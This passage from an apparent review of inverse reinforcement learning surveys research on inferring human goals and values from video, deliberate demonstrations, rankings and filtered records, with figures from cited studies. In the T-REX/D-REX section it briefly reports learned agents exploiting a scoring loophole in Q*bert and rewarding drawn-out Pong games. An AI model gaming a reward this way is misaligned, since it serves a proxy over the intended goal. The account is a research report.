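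Later work in 2026 looks more closely at what happens between the start and end of a task. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) presents a benchmark for tracking progress through mistakes and corrections. The model in *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) learns to predict progress and success, along with the type of failure, the actions associated with it and whether the robot is recovering.

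These models solve a different problem from IRL. They are given a written goal, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and estimate how close the robot is to reaching it. This is very useful for robots, but the models never have to infer what anyone wanted, and a high score doesn't show whether anyone was glad to have the cup on the shelf.

### IRL from a wearable camera

In *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rhinehart and Kitani (2016) tried to infer people's goals from video. Volunteers wore a camera on a hat in two homes, two offices and a laboratory. Software turned the video into an MDP as they moved around. The state was the person's position, the objects they were holding and the kind of room where they last stopped. The actions were moving, picking something up and putting something down.

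The learner started with no states, goals or map and added them as it went. Whenever the person stopped, the learner recorded the place as a goal and treated everything since the last stop as one trajectory. It then adjusted the reward function by comparing feature totals, as maximum causal entropy IRL does.

To predict where someone was heading, the learner used this rule:

P(goal) ∝ (prior probability of the goal) × exp(V(now) − V(start))

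V is the value of a position to someone heading for that goal, so the exponent measures the person's progress towards it. Suppose the kitchen and the bedroom are equally likely goals at first. If the person's steps raise V for the kitchen by 2 and lower V for the bedroom by 1, the kitchen becomes exp(3), or about 20, times as likely as the bedroom.

The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the person's true goal.

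| | IRL | Best alternative | Equal guess for every goal | IRL with actions and goals labelled by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 | 52% | 46% | 18% | 85% |
| Home 2 | 38% | 30% | 10% | 68% |
| Office 1 | 67% | 60% | 23% | 70% |
| Office 2 | 39% | 38% | 11% | 67% |
| Laboratory | 47% | 46% | 11% | 88% |

IRL did best in all five places, though only narrowly in two. The last column shows that much of the remaining error came from misrecognising actions and goals in the video. Recognition software has improved a great deal since 2016, so the same method would probably do better today.

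However, better recognition wouldn't fix the assumption that stopping marks a reached goal. People also stop to tie a shoelace, and someone walking to clear their head may reach their goal without stopping. The rewards could depend only on places, objects and actions, so the learner could find out that someone was going to the kitchen but not that they were avoiding a colleague.

The volunteers also followed scripts, such as getting a snack and a plate from the kitchen and eating at the dining table. They had helped write the scripts, which described things people naturally do there, but during filming their aim was to follow the script. The experiment is good evidence that IRL can predict where people are going from a head-mounted camera, but it is weak evidence that IRL can recover goals people set for themselves, and it didn't test values.

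### Recognising the right thing to do

Video also shows situations in which people have to consider each other. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models can identify the right thing to do in them. In one clip, the camera wearer comes across someone stuck in the mud. The model has to choose between stepping in to help, keeping a polite distance and offering encouragement, going to dry ground so that the other person can hold on to the wearer, taking another route, and "none of the above". It then has to choose the best reason. The right answer here is to help from dry ground, which balances cooperation against safety.

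The test has 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips, all from Ego4D, a collection of about 3,000 hours of first-person video. A model proposed the answers and human annotators checked them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 53.9%, while people scored 92.4%. On 200 questions that five annotators checked, the best model score was 64.7%. More than 70% of the models' errors came from poor judgement about norms, and fewer than a quarter came from misreading the scene.

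GPT-4o's score on new questions rose from 39.8% to 49.2% when it was given five similar cases from the collection. Randomly chosen cases raised it only to 41.3%, so most of the gain came from including people's judgements of similar situations.

Newer models do better, but they can be misled by what other people in the scene are doing. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 543 *EgoNormia* questions in which another person was doing something in the scene. Gemini 3 Flash, a model from 2025, chose the right action 66.9% of the time. That isn't directly comparable with the earlier 53.9%, because the questions are a selection and the model didn't have to give a reason. When *EgoGapBench* replaced "none of the above" with the other person's action, accuracy fell to 32.4%, and the model chose the new option in more than half of the questions. Using an action from an unrelated video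 instead had little effect.

Copying another person is sometimes reasonable, so Jung and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions in which it would clearly be a mistake. In one, the model sees a batter about to swing from a baseball umpire's viewpoint. The right answer is to lean forward and judge the pitch, because someone else is already batting. GPT-5.4 scored 66.1%, compared with 94.5% for the one person who took the test. Training five open models on ordinary first-person video made all of them worse. Jung and colleagues suggest that such video lets a model rely on the wearer's visible hands, which the test images don't show.

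This kind of confusion would be serious for a system that learns values, because if it attributes the batter's actions to the umpire, it will also attribute the batter's goals to the umpire.

*EgoNormia* mainly tests models' existing knowledge, using right answers that people supplied. The video shows the situation, much as a written description did for Delphi, but with details that a description might leave out, such as how deep the mud looks. All the annotators lived in the United States, and *EgoNormia* warns that its norms may not apply elsewhere. The models also received the clips without sound, so they had no audio to indicate whether the person in the mud was laughing or calling for help.

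*NormAct* (2026) tests whether models acting as simulated agents follow such social norms while doing a task whose instructions don't mention them. The agents struggled to infer and follow the norms, but did considerably better with a system that generated hints from the context.

### Wearable cameras and web video

A head-mounted camera shows roughly what the wearer could see, which helps a learner work out what the wearer knew. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the "closed" sign comes into view only at the door, the learner has good reason to think they didn't know it was closed until then. A web video shot from across the street would show the same walk and sign without making clear when the person could see the sign. But it may show the person look disappointed, which the head-mounted camera can't.

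People behave differently for different audiences. Someone who uploads a video of themselves playing or cooking is usually trying to entertain or teach, and is less likely to upload a cake that collapsed. People who wear a camera for research also know they are being recorded, and may follow instructions or tidy up first. The Minecraft data may reflect such a difference. As the policy trained on web videos, it kept getting better at predicting web players, but after seven passes through the data it began to get worse at predicting the paid players. Baker and colleagues suggest that the paid players may have played differently, or that their recordings may simply have looked different.

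Both sources raise questions about consent. The paid Minecraft players agreed to be recorded, and the software collected nothing unrelated to the game. The people who posted videos online had agreed to let others watch them, which is not the same as agreeing to let a machine infer their values. People who wear a camera can give proper consent, but the family, colleagues and strangers they film may not have been asked. Blurring those people's faces would protect them, but it would also remove some of the best evidence of how they felt about what the wearer did.

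Web video covers many more people and situations than video from wearable cameras. Baker and colleagues found 270,000 hours for a single game, about 90 times the size of Ego4D. But web video leaves out people who don't post videos, and the sample also depends on the search terms. Baker and colleagues' were mostly in English, with a few phrases in other languages. Researchers who use wearable cameras can choose their participants, but Rhinehart and Kitani's study covered only five places.

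A wearable camera can follow one person through a whole day, from studying to sitting the exam, and so record long plans that platform logs and short clips miss. But wearers can switch the camera off, and they seem most likely to do so during a quarrel, a visit to the doctor or a conversation with a friend in trouble, when their behaviour may reveal more about their values than it does during routine activities.

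## What is gained and lost by collecting demonstrations on purpose?

People who know that someone is watching may behave better than usual, but they may also try to make their behaviour easier to understand. A cook preparing chicken for dinner washes their hands and carries on. The same cook teaching a beginner might wash them slowly, in full view, and make a point of keeping the raw meat away from the salad. The lesson is a less accurate record of how the cook usually works, but it shows more about what the cook is trying to avoid.

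### Doing a task and showing it

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, who use a similar example, built a model of the difference. Their teacher imagines a learner who is using Bayesian IRL, and favours the paths that would lead this learner to the right reward function:

P(path | reward function) ∝ P(reward function | path)^α

The probability on the right is what the learner would assign to the true reward function after seeing the path. The exponent α measures how hard the teacher tries to be clear. At α = 0 every path is equally likely, and when α is large the teacher almost always picks the clearest one. The same reasoning applies to teaching with examples. The numbers 2, 18 and 202 explain "even" much better than 2, 2 and 2, although all of them are even.

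The researchers tested the model on people in two experiments. In the first, 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Two of the goals were on the right, one above the other. People could reach the upper goal by going right first or up first. Going right first initially looks like heading for the lower goal, so the model predicts that teachers will go up first. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference between the groups, people who were teaching took the clearer route in 1.8 out of 3 rounds on average, compared with 1.1 for people who were rewarded only for reaching the goal.

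In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour could be safe or make them lose 2 points. People who were just playing took an efficient route to the finish. Those who were teaching went out of their way to step on several safe colours, and walked back and forth over them. On average, the teachers went back to a square they had already visited 1.4 times, compared with 0.1 times for the other group. A standard IRL algorithm then inferred the rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths, although it had no information that anyone was teaching.

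However, Ho and colleagues had restricted the algorithm to rewards of zero or less for the coloured tiles. Without that restriction, it might have inferred that people enjoy walking back and forth on orange tiles. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that demonstrations rely on a shared understanding that the person means to convey something, which gives meaning to each pause, repetition and exaggeration. A learner without that understanding could easily assume that a person enjoys an action they are repeating only for emphasis.

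### When teaching has a price

Both groups in the tile experiment won about the same number of points, because walking back and forth over safe tiles didn't lose them any points. Teaching usually takes time or effort, so a person has to decide how much to give up for the learner's benefit. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this decision in a game where a person and a robot are both rewarded according to the person's reward function.

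In their main example, a person moves through a grid while the robot watches, and the robot then starts from a random square and acts alone. The grid has two areas with high rewards. Someone who ignores the robot goes straight to the better area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is but little else. A more instructive path visits both areas.

Suppose the better area is worth 5 points a turn, the other is worth 4, and every other square is worth nothing. The areas are six moves apart, and the person starts halfway between them with 12 turns. Going straight to the better area earns 50 points. Spending two turns in the lesser area first, to show the robot that this area is also valuable, and then crossing to the better one earns 23, which is 27 fewer. Now suppose the robot has six turns and starts one move from the lesser area and five from the better one. If it has learned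 about both areas, it earns 24 points by going to the lesser one and staying there. If it has learned only about the better one, it walks there and earns 10. The fuller demonstration therefore gains the robot 14 points each time it starts from that square, so two starts make up for the 27 points the person gave up.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found instructive paths by scoring each path on the reward it collects, minus a penalty for how far its features differ from those the robot would expect from someone with the true reward function. They simulated 500 random reward functions, with a robot that used maximum entropy IRL. The robot lost significantly less reward when it learned from instructive paths than when it learned from the most rewarding ones. It also learned best when its model allowed for some errors by the person, because many reward functions lead to the same perfect path.

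A person may have to give up very little to teach a robot more about their values. In their second example, someone values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. The person can make two items, after which the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then infer only that staples are worth more than paperclips, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is better whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55, with the two values adding up to 1.

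Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach, even if the algorithm assumes they are just doing the task. Their solution for both players requires the person and the robot to agree on a strategy beforehand, which they admit is infeasible in reality. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to compute solutions that doesn't require the person to be rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the simulated person still chose to teach.

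### How few demonstrations can be enough

A good teacher also chooses which situations to demonstrate. Suppose a driver who never makes mistakes values the coastal view at 2.9 minutes of extra driving. If the driver takes the coast road when it is 2 minutes slower and refuses it when it is 3 minutes slower, these two choices show that the view is worth between 2 and 3 minutes. A thousand refusals at a junction where the coast road is 5 minutes slower would show only that the view is worth less than 5.

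Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general method. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, each demonstrated action rules out every reward function under which another action would have been better. Their algorithm selects demonstrations as follows:

1. Find the best policy for the true reward function, and list everything that the complete policy would reveal about the rewards.
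2. Remove any item that follows from the others.
3. Generate possible demonstrations from every starting point and note which items each one reveals.
4. Pick the demonstration that reveals the most remaining items, and repeat until none are left.

No set of demonstrations can identify a single reward function, so the aim is to narrow the candidates to those that lead to the same best policy.

In a small grid with one grey square, for example, a walker who avoids the grey square without taking a longer route shows that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally good. A walker who starts in the top right corner has to take a longer route to avoid it, so that single walk reveals as much as the complete policy would.

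Brown and Niekum tested the algorithm on 20 random grids of 81 squares with eight features. It chose 17 single actions on average, and a learner that saw only those actions chose the wrong action in 0.7% of squares. An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes stopped too soon, after about 8 actions, and its learner chose wrongly in 19% of squares. It also took nearly three hours, while the new algorithm took about a second.

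The algorithm has to start with the true reward function, so it can't discover anyone's values. It is useful for measuring how close other ways of choosing demonstrations come to what a nearly perfect teacher could achieve. Human teachers have some idea of their own preferences, but they can't calculate which demonstrations would rule out the most alternative reward functions.

The learner can also work out when it has seen enough demonstrations. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024), the robot samples many reward functions that could explain the demonstrations. For each one, it calculates how much reward its current policy would lose compared with the best policy. This loss is a percentage, where 0% means as good as the best policy and 100% means as bad as acting at random. The robot stops asking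 for demonstrations once it can be confident that the loss is below a chosen limit under at least 95% of the sampled reward functions.

Eleven people tried this with a limit of 30%, along with two simpler stopping rules. They taught a robot to cross a grid and to drive in a simple simulation, then rated its learned policy on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Stopping rule | Grid: situations demonstrated | Grid: rating | Driving: situations demonstrated | Driving: rating |
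|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that the loss is below 30% | 22% | 4.3 | 25% | 4.2 |
| Policy has stopped changing | 45% | 3.5 | 69% | 3.0 |
| Policy predicts demonstrations set aside for testing | 64% | 4.0 | 60% | 4.0 |

The differences in ratings weren't statistically significant, but the reduction in demonstrations was. An older guarantee, based on Abbeel and Ng's work, would have required about 180,000 demonstrations for the same limit. The robot also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from a simulated demonstrator that picked situations at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people chose more informative examples, although 14% of those examples in the grid and 8% in the driving task were mistakes.

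The robot's confidence is only as good as its list of features, which might leave out something like the coastal view.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson

If people teach differently from how they act, it seems sensible to design learners on the assumption that demonstrations are meant to teach. Brown and Niekum built a learner that favours reward functions under which the demonstrations would be both optimal and informative. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster than ordinary Bayesian IRL. But their own algorithm had chosen the demonstrations, so the assumption was correct in this test.

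Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when that assumption is wrong. In their example, a robot sees someone choose between two equally good routes, one over grass and one over pavement. The robot starts with a 50% probability that walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a person who is simply walking takes each route half the time, but a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is fine. If it is forbidden, both stay on the pavement.

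Now the person takes the pavement. A robot that expects ordinary behaviour lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. A robot that expects a lesson lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. The first robot has learned less than it could have if the person was teaching, but the second has become certain of something that may well be false if the person was just walking.

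Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is always at least as bad as the first, as long as three conditions hold. Each robot must respond as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. The person and the robot must share the same measure of success. And a person who teaches must do at least as well with the first robot as one who doesn't. The possible pairings then rank as follows, from best to worst:

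1. A teacher, with a robot that expects a lesson.
2. A teacher, with a robot that expects ordinary behaviour.
3. Someone who isn't teaching, with a robot that expects ordinary behaviour.
4. Someone who isn't teaching, with a robot that expects a lesson.

They then tested both robots on the paths from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. The worst pairing was again the robot designed for teaching with people who were just playing. But even with people who were trying to teach, the robot designed for ordinary behaviour did slightly better than the other robot, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach were better described by the model of teaching, and the other 30% behaved more like people who were just playing. Simulations suggested that this mixture would lower the accuracy of the robot designed for teaching to 90%. That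 isn't enough to explain the whole result, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways.

A more accurate model of teachers might not help either. Milli and Dragan give a small example in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, but is worse at identifying the goals behind it. It better predicts actions that reveal the goal under either model, but does worse on ambiguous ones. Shah and colleagues' simulated walkers showed the same gap between predicting moves and inferring rewards, but in Milli and Dragan's example the gap appears even though both models are meant to describe the same teachers.

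For now, it seems safest to ask people to teach and then interpret what they do as ordinary behaviour. The result is also a reason not to treat old records as lessons. A driver whose navigation log never includes the coast road may be indifferent to it, and wasn't trying to teach anyone to avoid it.

### Designing the situation instead of the lesson

Researchers can also arrange a situation in which ordinary choices are informative, without asking anyone to teach. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with a cooking game in *Culturally-attuned AI*, a University of Washington study of whether a machine could learn a group's altruism by watching its members, as a child does. The participants were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino.

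Each player controlled a chef who earned 10 points for every onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. A second chef, in the kitchen next door, had to walk much further to fetch onions, and called for help when passing the counter between the kitchens. The player could leave an onion on the counter, but this left less time to make soup. Players didn't know that a computer program controlled the other chef.

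This design provides much of what ordinary records lack. The researchers knew the outcome of every action and what else the player could have done, and they had ensured that helping required a sacrifice. By contrast, a log of charitable donations seldom shows what else a donor could have done with the money or whether they noticed that someone needed it.

The learner used 2,958 onion deliveries from the first round, each lasting from when a player picked up an onion until they put it down. In 476 of them, the onion went to the other chef. The researchers described each moment of the game with 18 numbers. Some covered the player's position relative to the onions, the stove and the shared counter, the direction they were facing, and whether they were carrying an onion along the shortest path to the stove. Others showed whether there were onions in the pot or on the counter, and whether either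 chef was holding one. The researchers then used a version of maximum entropy IRL with a neural network to infer one reward function for each group.

| | White participants | Latino participants |
|---|---|---|
| Onions shared per soup delivered | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Learned reward when the other chef has an onion | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Learned reward when there are onions in the player's own pot | 1 | 1 |

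The groups rank in the same order by learned reward as by behaviour. But the rewards don't show that Latino participants cared more than three times as much about the other chef, because part of the reward for sharing comes from other features, such as an onion on the counter.

The researchers then applied the learned reward functions to six kitchens with different layouts and, in each, compared the average reward along a path for sharing an onion with that along a path to the player's own stove. Sharing scored relatively higher under the Latino group's reward function in all six. The participants had played only in the original kitchen, so this test shows that the difference between the two reward functions persists in new layouts, but not that people would behave the same way there.

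The last test used a new game about money. At every step, an artificial agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent, and it lost a point whenever it ran out. The researchers manually matched "the other chef has an onion" to "the other agent has money" and carried over the rewards of 0.08 and 0.27. The agent with the higher reward gave more often, as one would expect when its reward for the same outcome was over three times as large. No people have played the money game yet, and Oliveira and colleagues say that testing it on them would be informative. If White and Latino players didn't differ in the predicted way, that would suggest the learned rewards were specific to the onion game and didn't capture generosity.

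### Do the learned rewards describe a culture?

The study shows that IRL can learn different reward functions from two groups that, on average, play a game differently. It provides much weaker evidence that those reward functions describe cultural values.

The groups differed by 0.10 onions per soup on average, while the standard deviation was 0.21 among White participants and 0.28 among Latino participants. Many White participants must therefore have shared more than many Latino participants did. A machine that applied a group's reward function to an individual would often be wrong about that person.

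The groups also differed in gender and political leaning. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants. In the White group, 41% placed themselves in the political centre, compared with 21% in the Latino group. Oliveira and colleagues report that both factors influenced behaviour and deserve further study. The learner received only the group labels, so it would attribute any effect of these differences to culture.

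Behaviour also changed quickly. In the second round, participants worked in the less convenient kitchen, and half had a partner who gave them onions. Those who received help shared about twice as many onions per soup in the third round as in the first, while the others hardly changed. One minute of help from a computer-controlled partner therefore had an effect at least as large as the difference between the groups, which was no longer statistically significant by the third round. A learner trained on the third round would have inferred different "values" from the same people than one trained on the first.

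The features didn't include the other chef's call for help or either player's score, so the learner couldn't distinguish someone who wanted to correct an unfair arrangement from someone who found the calls annoying. Nobody asked the participants why they shared, or whether they thought they should have shared more.

### Learning how people weigh named values

In the cooking game, the researchers decided after the fact that a reward for the other chef's onions stood for altruism. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead start with a list of named values that matter in the task. Their method learns what each value means in that task, expressed as a separate reward function, and how much weight each person gives it.

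In a driving example, the list might contain speed, comfort and low pollution. The learner would find out how well each road serves each value, and then infer from a driver's routes that the driver weights speed at 0.6, comfort at 0.3 and low pollution at 0.1. These weights are easier to check than 360 million road rewards, because a driver could look at the three weights and object. The weights could also carry over to a new city, as long as the values mean the same thing there.

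But someone has to supply the list of values. If a driver takes the river road because it reminds them of their father, the method can only explain the choice in terms of speed, comfort and pollution. It also assumes that people act mainly on their values, so it takes little account of habit, temptation or pressure from others.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. In the route simulation, the values were correlated, which made the weights harder to learn. If the fastest road is usually also the cleanest, a driver's choices don't show whether they care about speed or cleanliness. A designer could add junctions where the fastest road is the dirtiest to separate the two. Researchers can use simulated people to test whether an algorithm recovers the weights they put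 in, but not whether real people have stable weights.

### What the demonstrations leave out

Collected demonstrations usually cover few situations, and what a system learns from them can fail to extend to others. Suppose a developer wants a chat assistant to behave well when it faces an ethical dilemma, and collects examples that closely resemble the dilemmas in a particular test. The assistant might then do well on the test and behave no better anywhere else. Training it on a different kind of example, such as good advice to people facing their own dilemmas, might improve its behaviour in more situations, but the developer would need a separate test to find out.

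A collection that covers exactly the cases someone plans to test may give a misleading impression of success. This is a reason to test a reward function learned through IRL in situations the collector didn't design, with people who can say whether they approve of the result.

The designer also decides which choices people have. In the cooking game, a player could share an onion or keep it, but couldn't suggest taking turns in the better kitchen. How a choice is presented also affects what people do. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study by Cronk, who found that Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If the moves and payoffs are the same under both descriptions, a learner that records only these would have to infer two different reward functions for the same culture.

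People in a study may also try to look generous or competent, and the equipment can be hard to use. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) notes that people often give poor demonstrations because robots are hard to operate remotely, have many joints to control, or demand too much attention. Someone who jerks a robot arm towards a cup probably doesn't value jerky movements. Bıyık instead lets people compare the robot's attempts, which is easier, but each answer gives much less information.

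Even a skilled, natural demonstration may not show how the person wants a machine to behave. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, found that people tend to prefer an automated car that drives much more defensively than they do. They also tend to prefer the style they *think* is their own, so someone who asks for a car that drives like them may be describing a more cautious driver than they are. In a later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic, and only some preferred a style like their own.

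One explanation is that people drive more aggressively than they think anyone should, so their demonstrations misrepresent what they endorse. Another is that the same manoeuvre feels different to a passenger, who can't brake and doesn't know what the car will do next. The demonstrations would then accurately show a driver's preferences, but the car should be learning a passenger's. Recording more hours of driving wouldn't correct either problem, but letting people ride in the car and say what they would change might.

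Finally, deliberate collection costs money. The cooking study paid participants $2 each for about ten minutes. The total was about $600, or 20 cents for each onion delivery that the learner used. At that price, a collection as large as Google's 110 million trips would cost $22 million, not including task design or data checking. This is one reason to try sorting existing demonstrations by quality first.

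## Can filtering, weighting or mixing make ordinary records usable?

Collecting more records reduces random error but leaves systematic error as it was. Suppose we want to know how many extra minutes the average driver would accept for the coastal view. Each recorded trip gives a rough estimate, and these estimates have a spread (standard deviation) of 3 minutes. They are also 0.3 minutes too low on average, because the navigation app keeps recommending the fast road. The typical size of the total error is:

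total error = √(systematic error² + spread² / number of records)

The figures in this table are invented, and the errors are in minutes.

| | Records | Spread | Systematic error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trips | 100 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary trips | 1,000,000 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Careful demonstrations | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Careful demonstrations by people who behave unnaturally | 100 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
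| Ordinary trips after filtering | 10,000 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A billion ordinary trips would still leave an error of 0.30. A hundred careful demonstrations leave a smaller error, even if people behave a little unnaturally when watched. The last row shows that a filter that discarded 99% of the trips but halved the systematic error would also leave a smaller error than the full million trips.

Recorded trips alone don't show how large their systematic error is, and a filter that removes the wrong trips will increase that error. Someone has to supply extra information, such as which records are better, who is skilled or which attempts failed.

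### Ranking imperfect performances

Standard IRL looks for a reward function that makes the recorded behaviour nearly optimal, so a machine that learns from mediocre drivers tends to drive like them. Ranking the recordings can help it do better than those drivers. Suppose three drives to the same place took 30, 27 and 25 minutes, and someone ranks the quicker ones higher. The machine can infer that shorter drives are better and prefer a 20-minute route that nobody took.

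Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and training adjusts the network until higher-ranked trajectories have higher total rewards. The probability that trajectory B ranks above trajectory A is the noisy choice formula with two options:

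P(B above A) = exp(total reward of B) / (exp(total reward of A) + exp(total reward of B))

T-REX learned rewards for eight Atari video games, using 12 ranked recordings of partly trained software players for each game, with the score hidden from the network. New software players trained on these rewards beat the best recording in seven of the games. In Breakout they averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best recording, but in Hero they scored zero, compared with 13,235.

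Rankings from people were less accurate. Paid workers who watched pairs of recordings agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

A learner can also infer the wrong reward from a ranking, because it may reward anything that increases with rank. If the 25-minute driver saved time by speeding, the learner might reward speed, and the machine would then drive faster than any demonstrator. Similarly, in the video game Pong, the learned rewards were higher for long games that neither side clearly won.

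Many archives have no rankings, but D-REX, the method introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), can generate them. It first copies the demonstrator's policy, then replaces a growing share of the copy's actions with random ones and ranks the noisier versions lower. T-REX then learns a reward function from these rankings. The resulting agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, although in the game Q*bert they did so by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

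The paper also gives a condition under which the machine is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator. The demonstrator's score must fall short of the best possible score by more than the combined loss from errors in the learned rewards and in the machine's training. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the rewards can lower the total score by 2 points, so the machine is not guaranteed to beat a demonstrator within 2 points of the best possible score.

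D-REX assumes that random actions make things worse, which is reasonable for a video game, where the player is trying to score. But random changes to a smoker's day would probably reduce the number of cigarettes, so D-REX would rank the days with the fewest cigarettes lowest. It might then infer that the smoker wants to smoke even more than they already do.

### Weighting people by skill and learning from failures

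If we know who is skilled, we can give their choices more weight. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods by Beliaev and colleagues that estimate each demonstrator's expertise or noise level. In the noisy choice formula, this means giving each person their own β.

Suppose one driver takes the fast road at the first junction 95% of the time and another takes it 60% of the time. If we assume that both value saving a minute at 0.40, the first driver's β is 1.47 and the second's is 0.20. Each of the first driver's choices therefore has about seven times as much influence on the learned rewards. But the second driver may choose just as carefully and care less about saving five minutes. Weighting by skill treats a difference in what people want as a difference in skill, unless we already know that they want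 the same thing.

Failed attempts can help too, if someone labels them as failures. Brown and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Shiarlis and colleagues that extends maximum entropy IRL to look for a policy that matches the feature totals of successful attempts but not those of failed ones. For example, good and bad attempts at parking both involve slowing down and reversing, but only the bad ones involve hitting the kerb. Labels let the learner penalise hitting the kerb, when it might otherwise infer that some drivers want to do so.

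Some failed attempts are usable only if someone records how they failed. Grollman and Billard's 2011 method learns from people who never complete the task, but someone first has to sort their attempts into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short.

### Keeping every reward that fits imperfect people

Kim and colleagues' method doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. Instead, someone states a limit for each person on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit, so adding more people can only shrink this set.

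Suppose 20 commuters each know a different shortcut. Nobody takes the best route, and 19 of the 20 miss any given shortcut. If a learner pools their trips and assumes that everyone knew all the roads, it may conclude that people dislike shortcuts. Ranking the commuters wouldn't help much, because they may all be equally good, but their combined trips include every shortcut.

Kim and colleagues simulated this on a grid with 20 portals, where each walker knew about only one. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned rewards, so 0 would be ideal. As the number of walkers rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy IRL.

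They also trained a language model on arithmetic problems with five tools, using demonstrators who each handled only one tool correctly. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores were higher for a perfect answer than for a nearly perfect one 75% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The results depend heavily on the stated limits. A limit that is too strict may exclude the person's true reward function, and one that is too loose excludes almost nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when nobody knows them, but that requires some other way of telling whether the learned rewards are good. Even correct limits leave useless candidates, such as a reward function that gives everything the same value. The method therefore picks the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline, such as acting at random. It also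 assumes that all the demonstrators share the same goal. That assumption suits commuters who all want to get to work quickly, but it fails if they disagree about whether the view is worth the extra time.

### Does better data beat more data?

Robotics provides the clearest evidence, because researchers can train a robot on different selections of data and count how often it succeeds. These experiments mostly use imitation learning, so they test whether the data produce a capable robot, not whether a learner could infer the right rewards from the data.

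Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. For each task in their collection, known as robomimic, they gathered 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator and 300 from six operators of mixed skill, then trained several algorithms on them. The table shows success rates for fitting a square nut over a rod in simulation.

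| Training data | Simple imitation | Imitation with memory of earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations by the better operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| The same, plus 100 by the worst operators | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus 100 by adequate operators instead | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| All 300 by the six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 200 by one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Both algorithms performed better with the 200 expert demonstrations than with the 300 mixed ones. However, including the worst operators' demonstrations harmed only the simple algorithm. It improved the one with memory, perhaps because that algorithm can use a few earlier movements to identify which operator's style to continue. Whether a demonstration is worth keeping therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

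Newer methods estimate each demonstration's effect on the trained robot. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a robot on all the demonstrations.
2. Let it attempt the task 25 to 100 times, and record which attempts succeed.
3. Estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in each attempt, without retraining the robot.
4. Add up each demonstration's contributions to successful attempts, subtract its contributions to failures, and keep the demonstrations with the highest scores.

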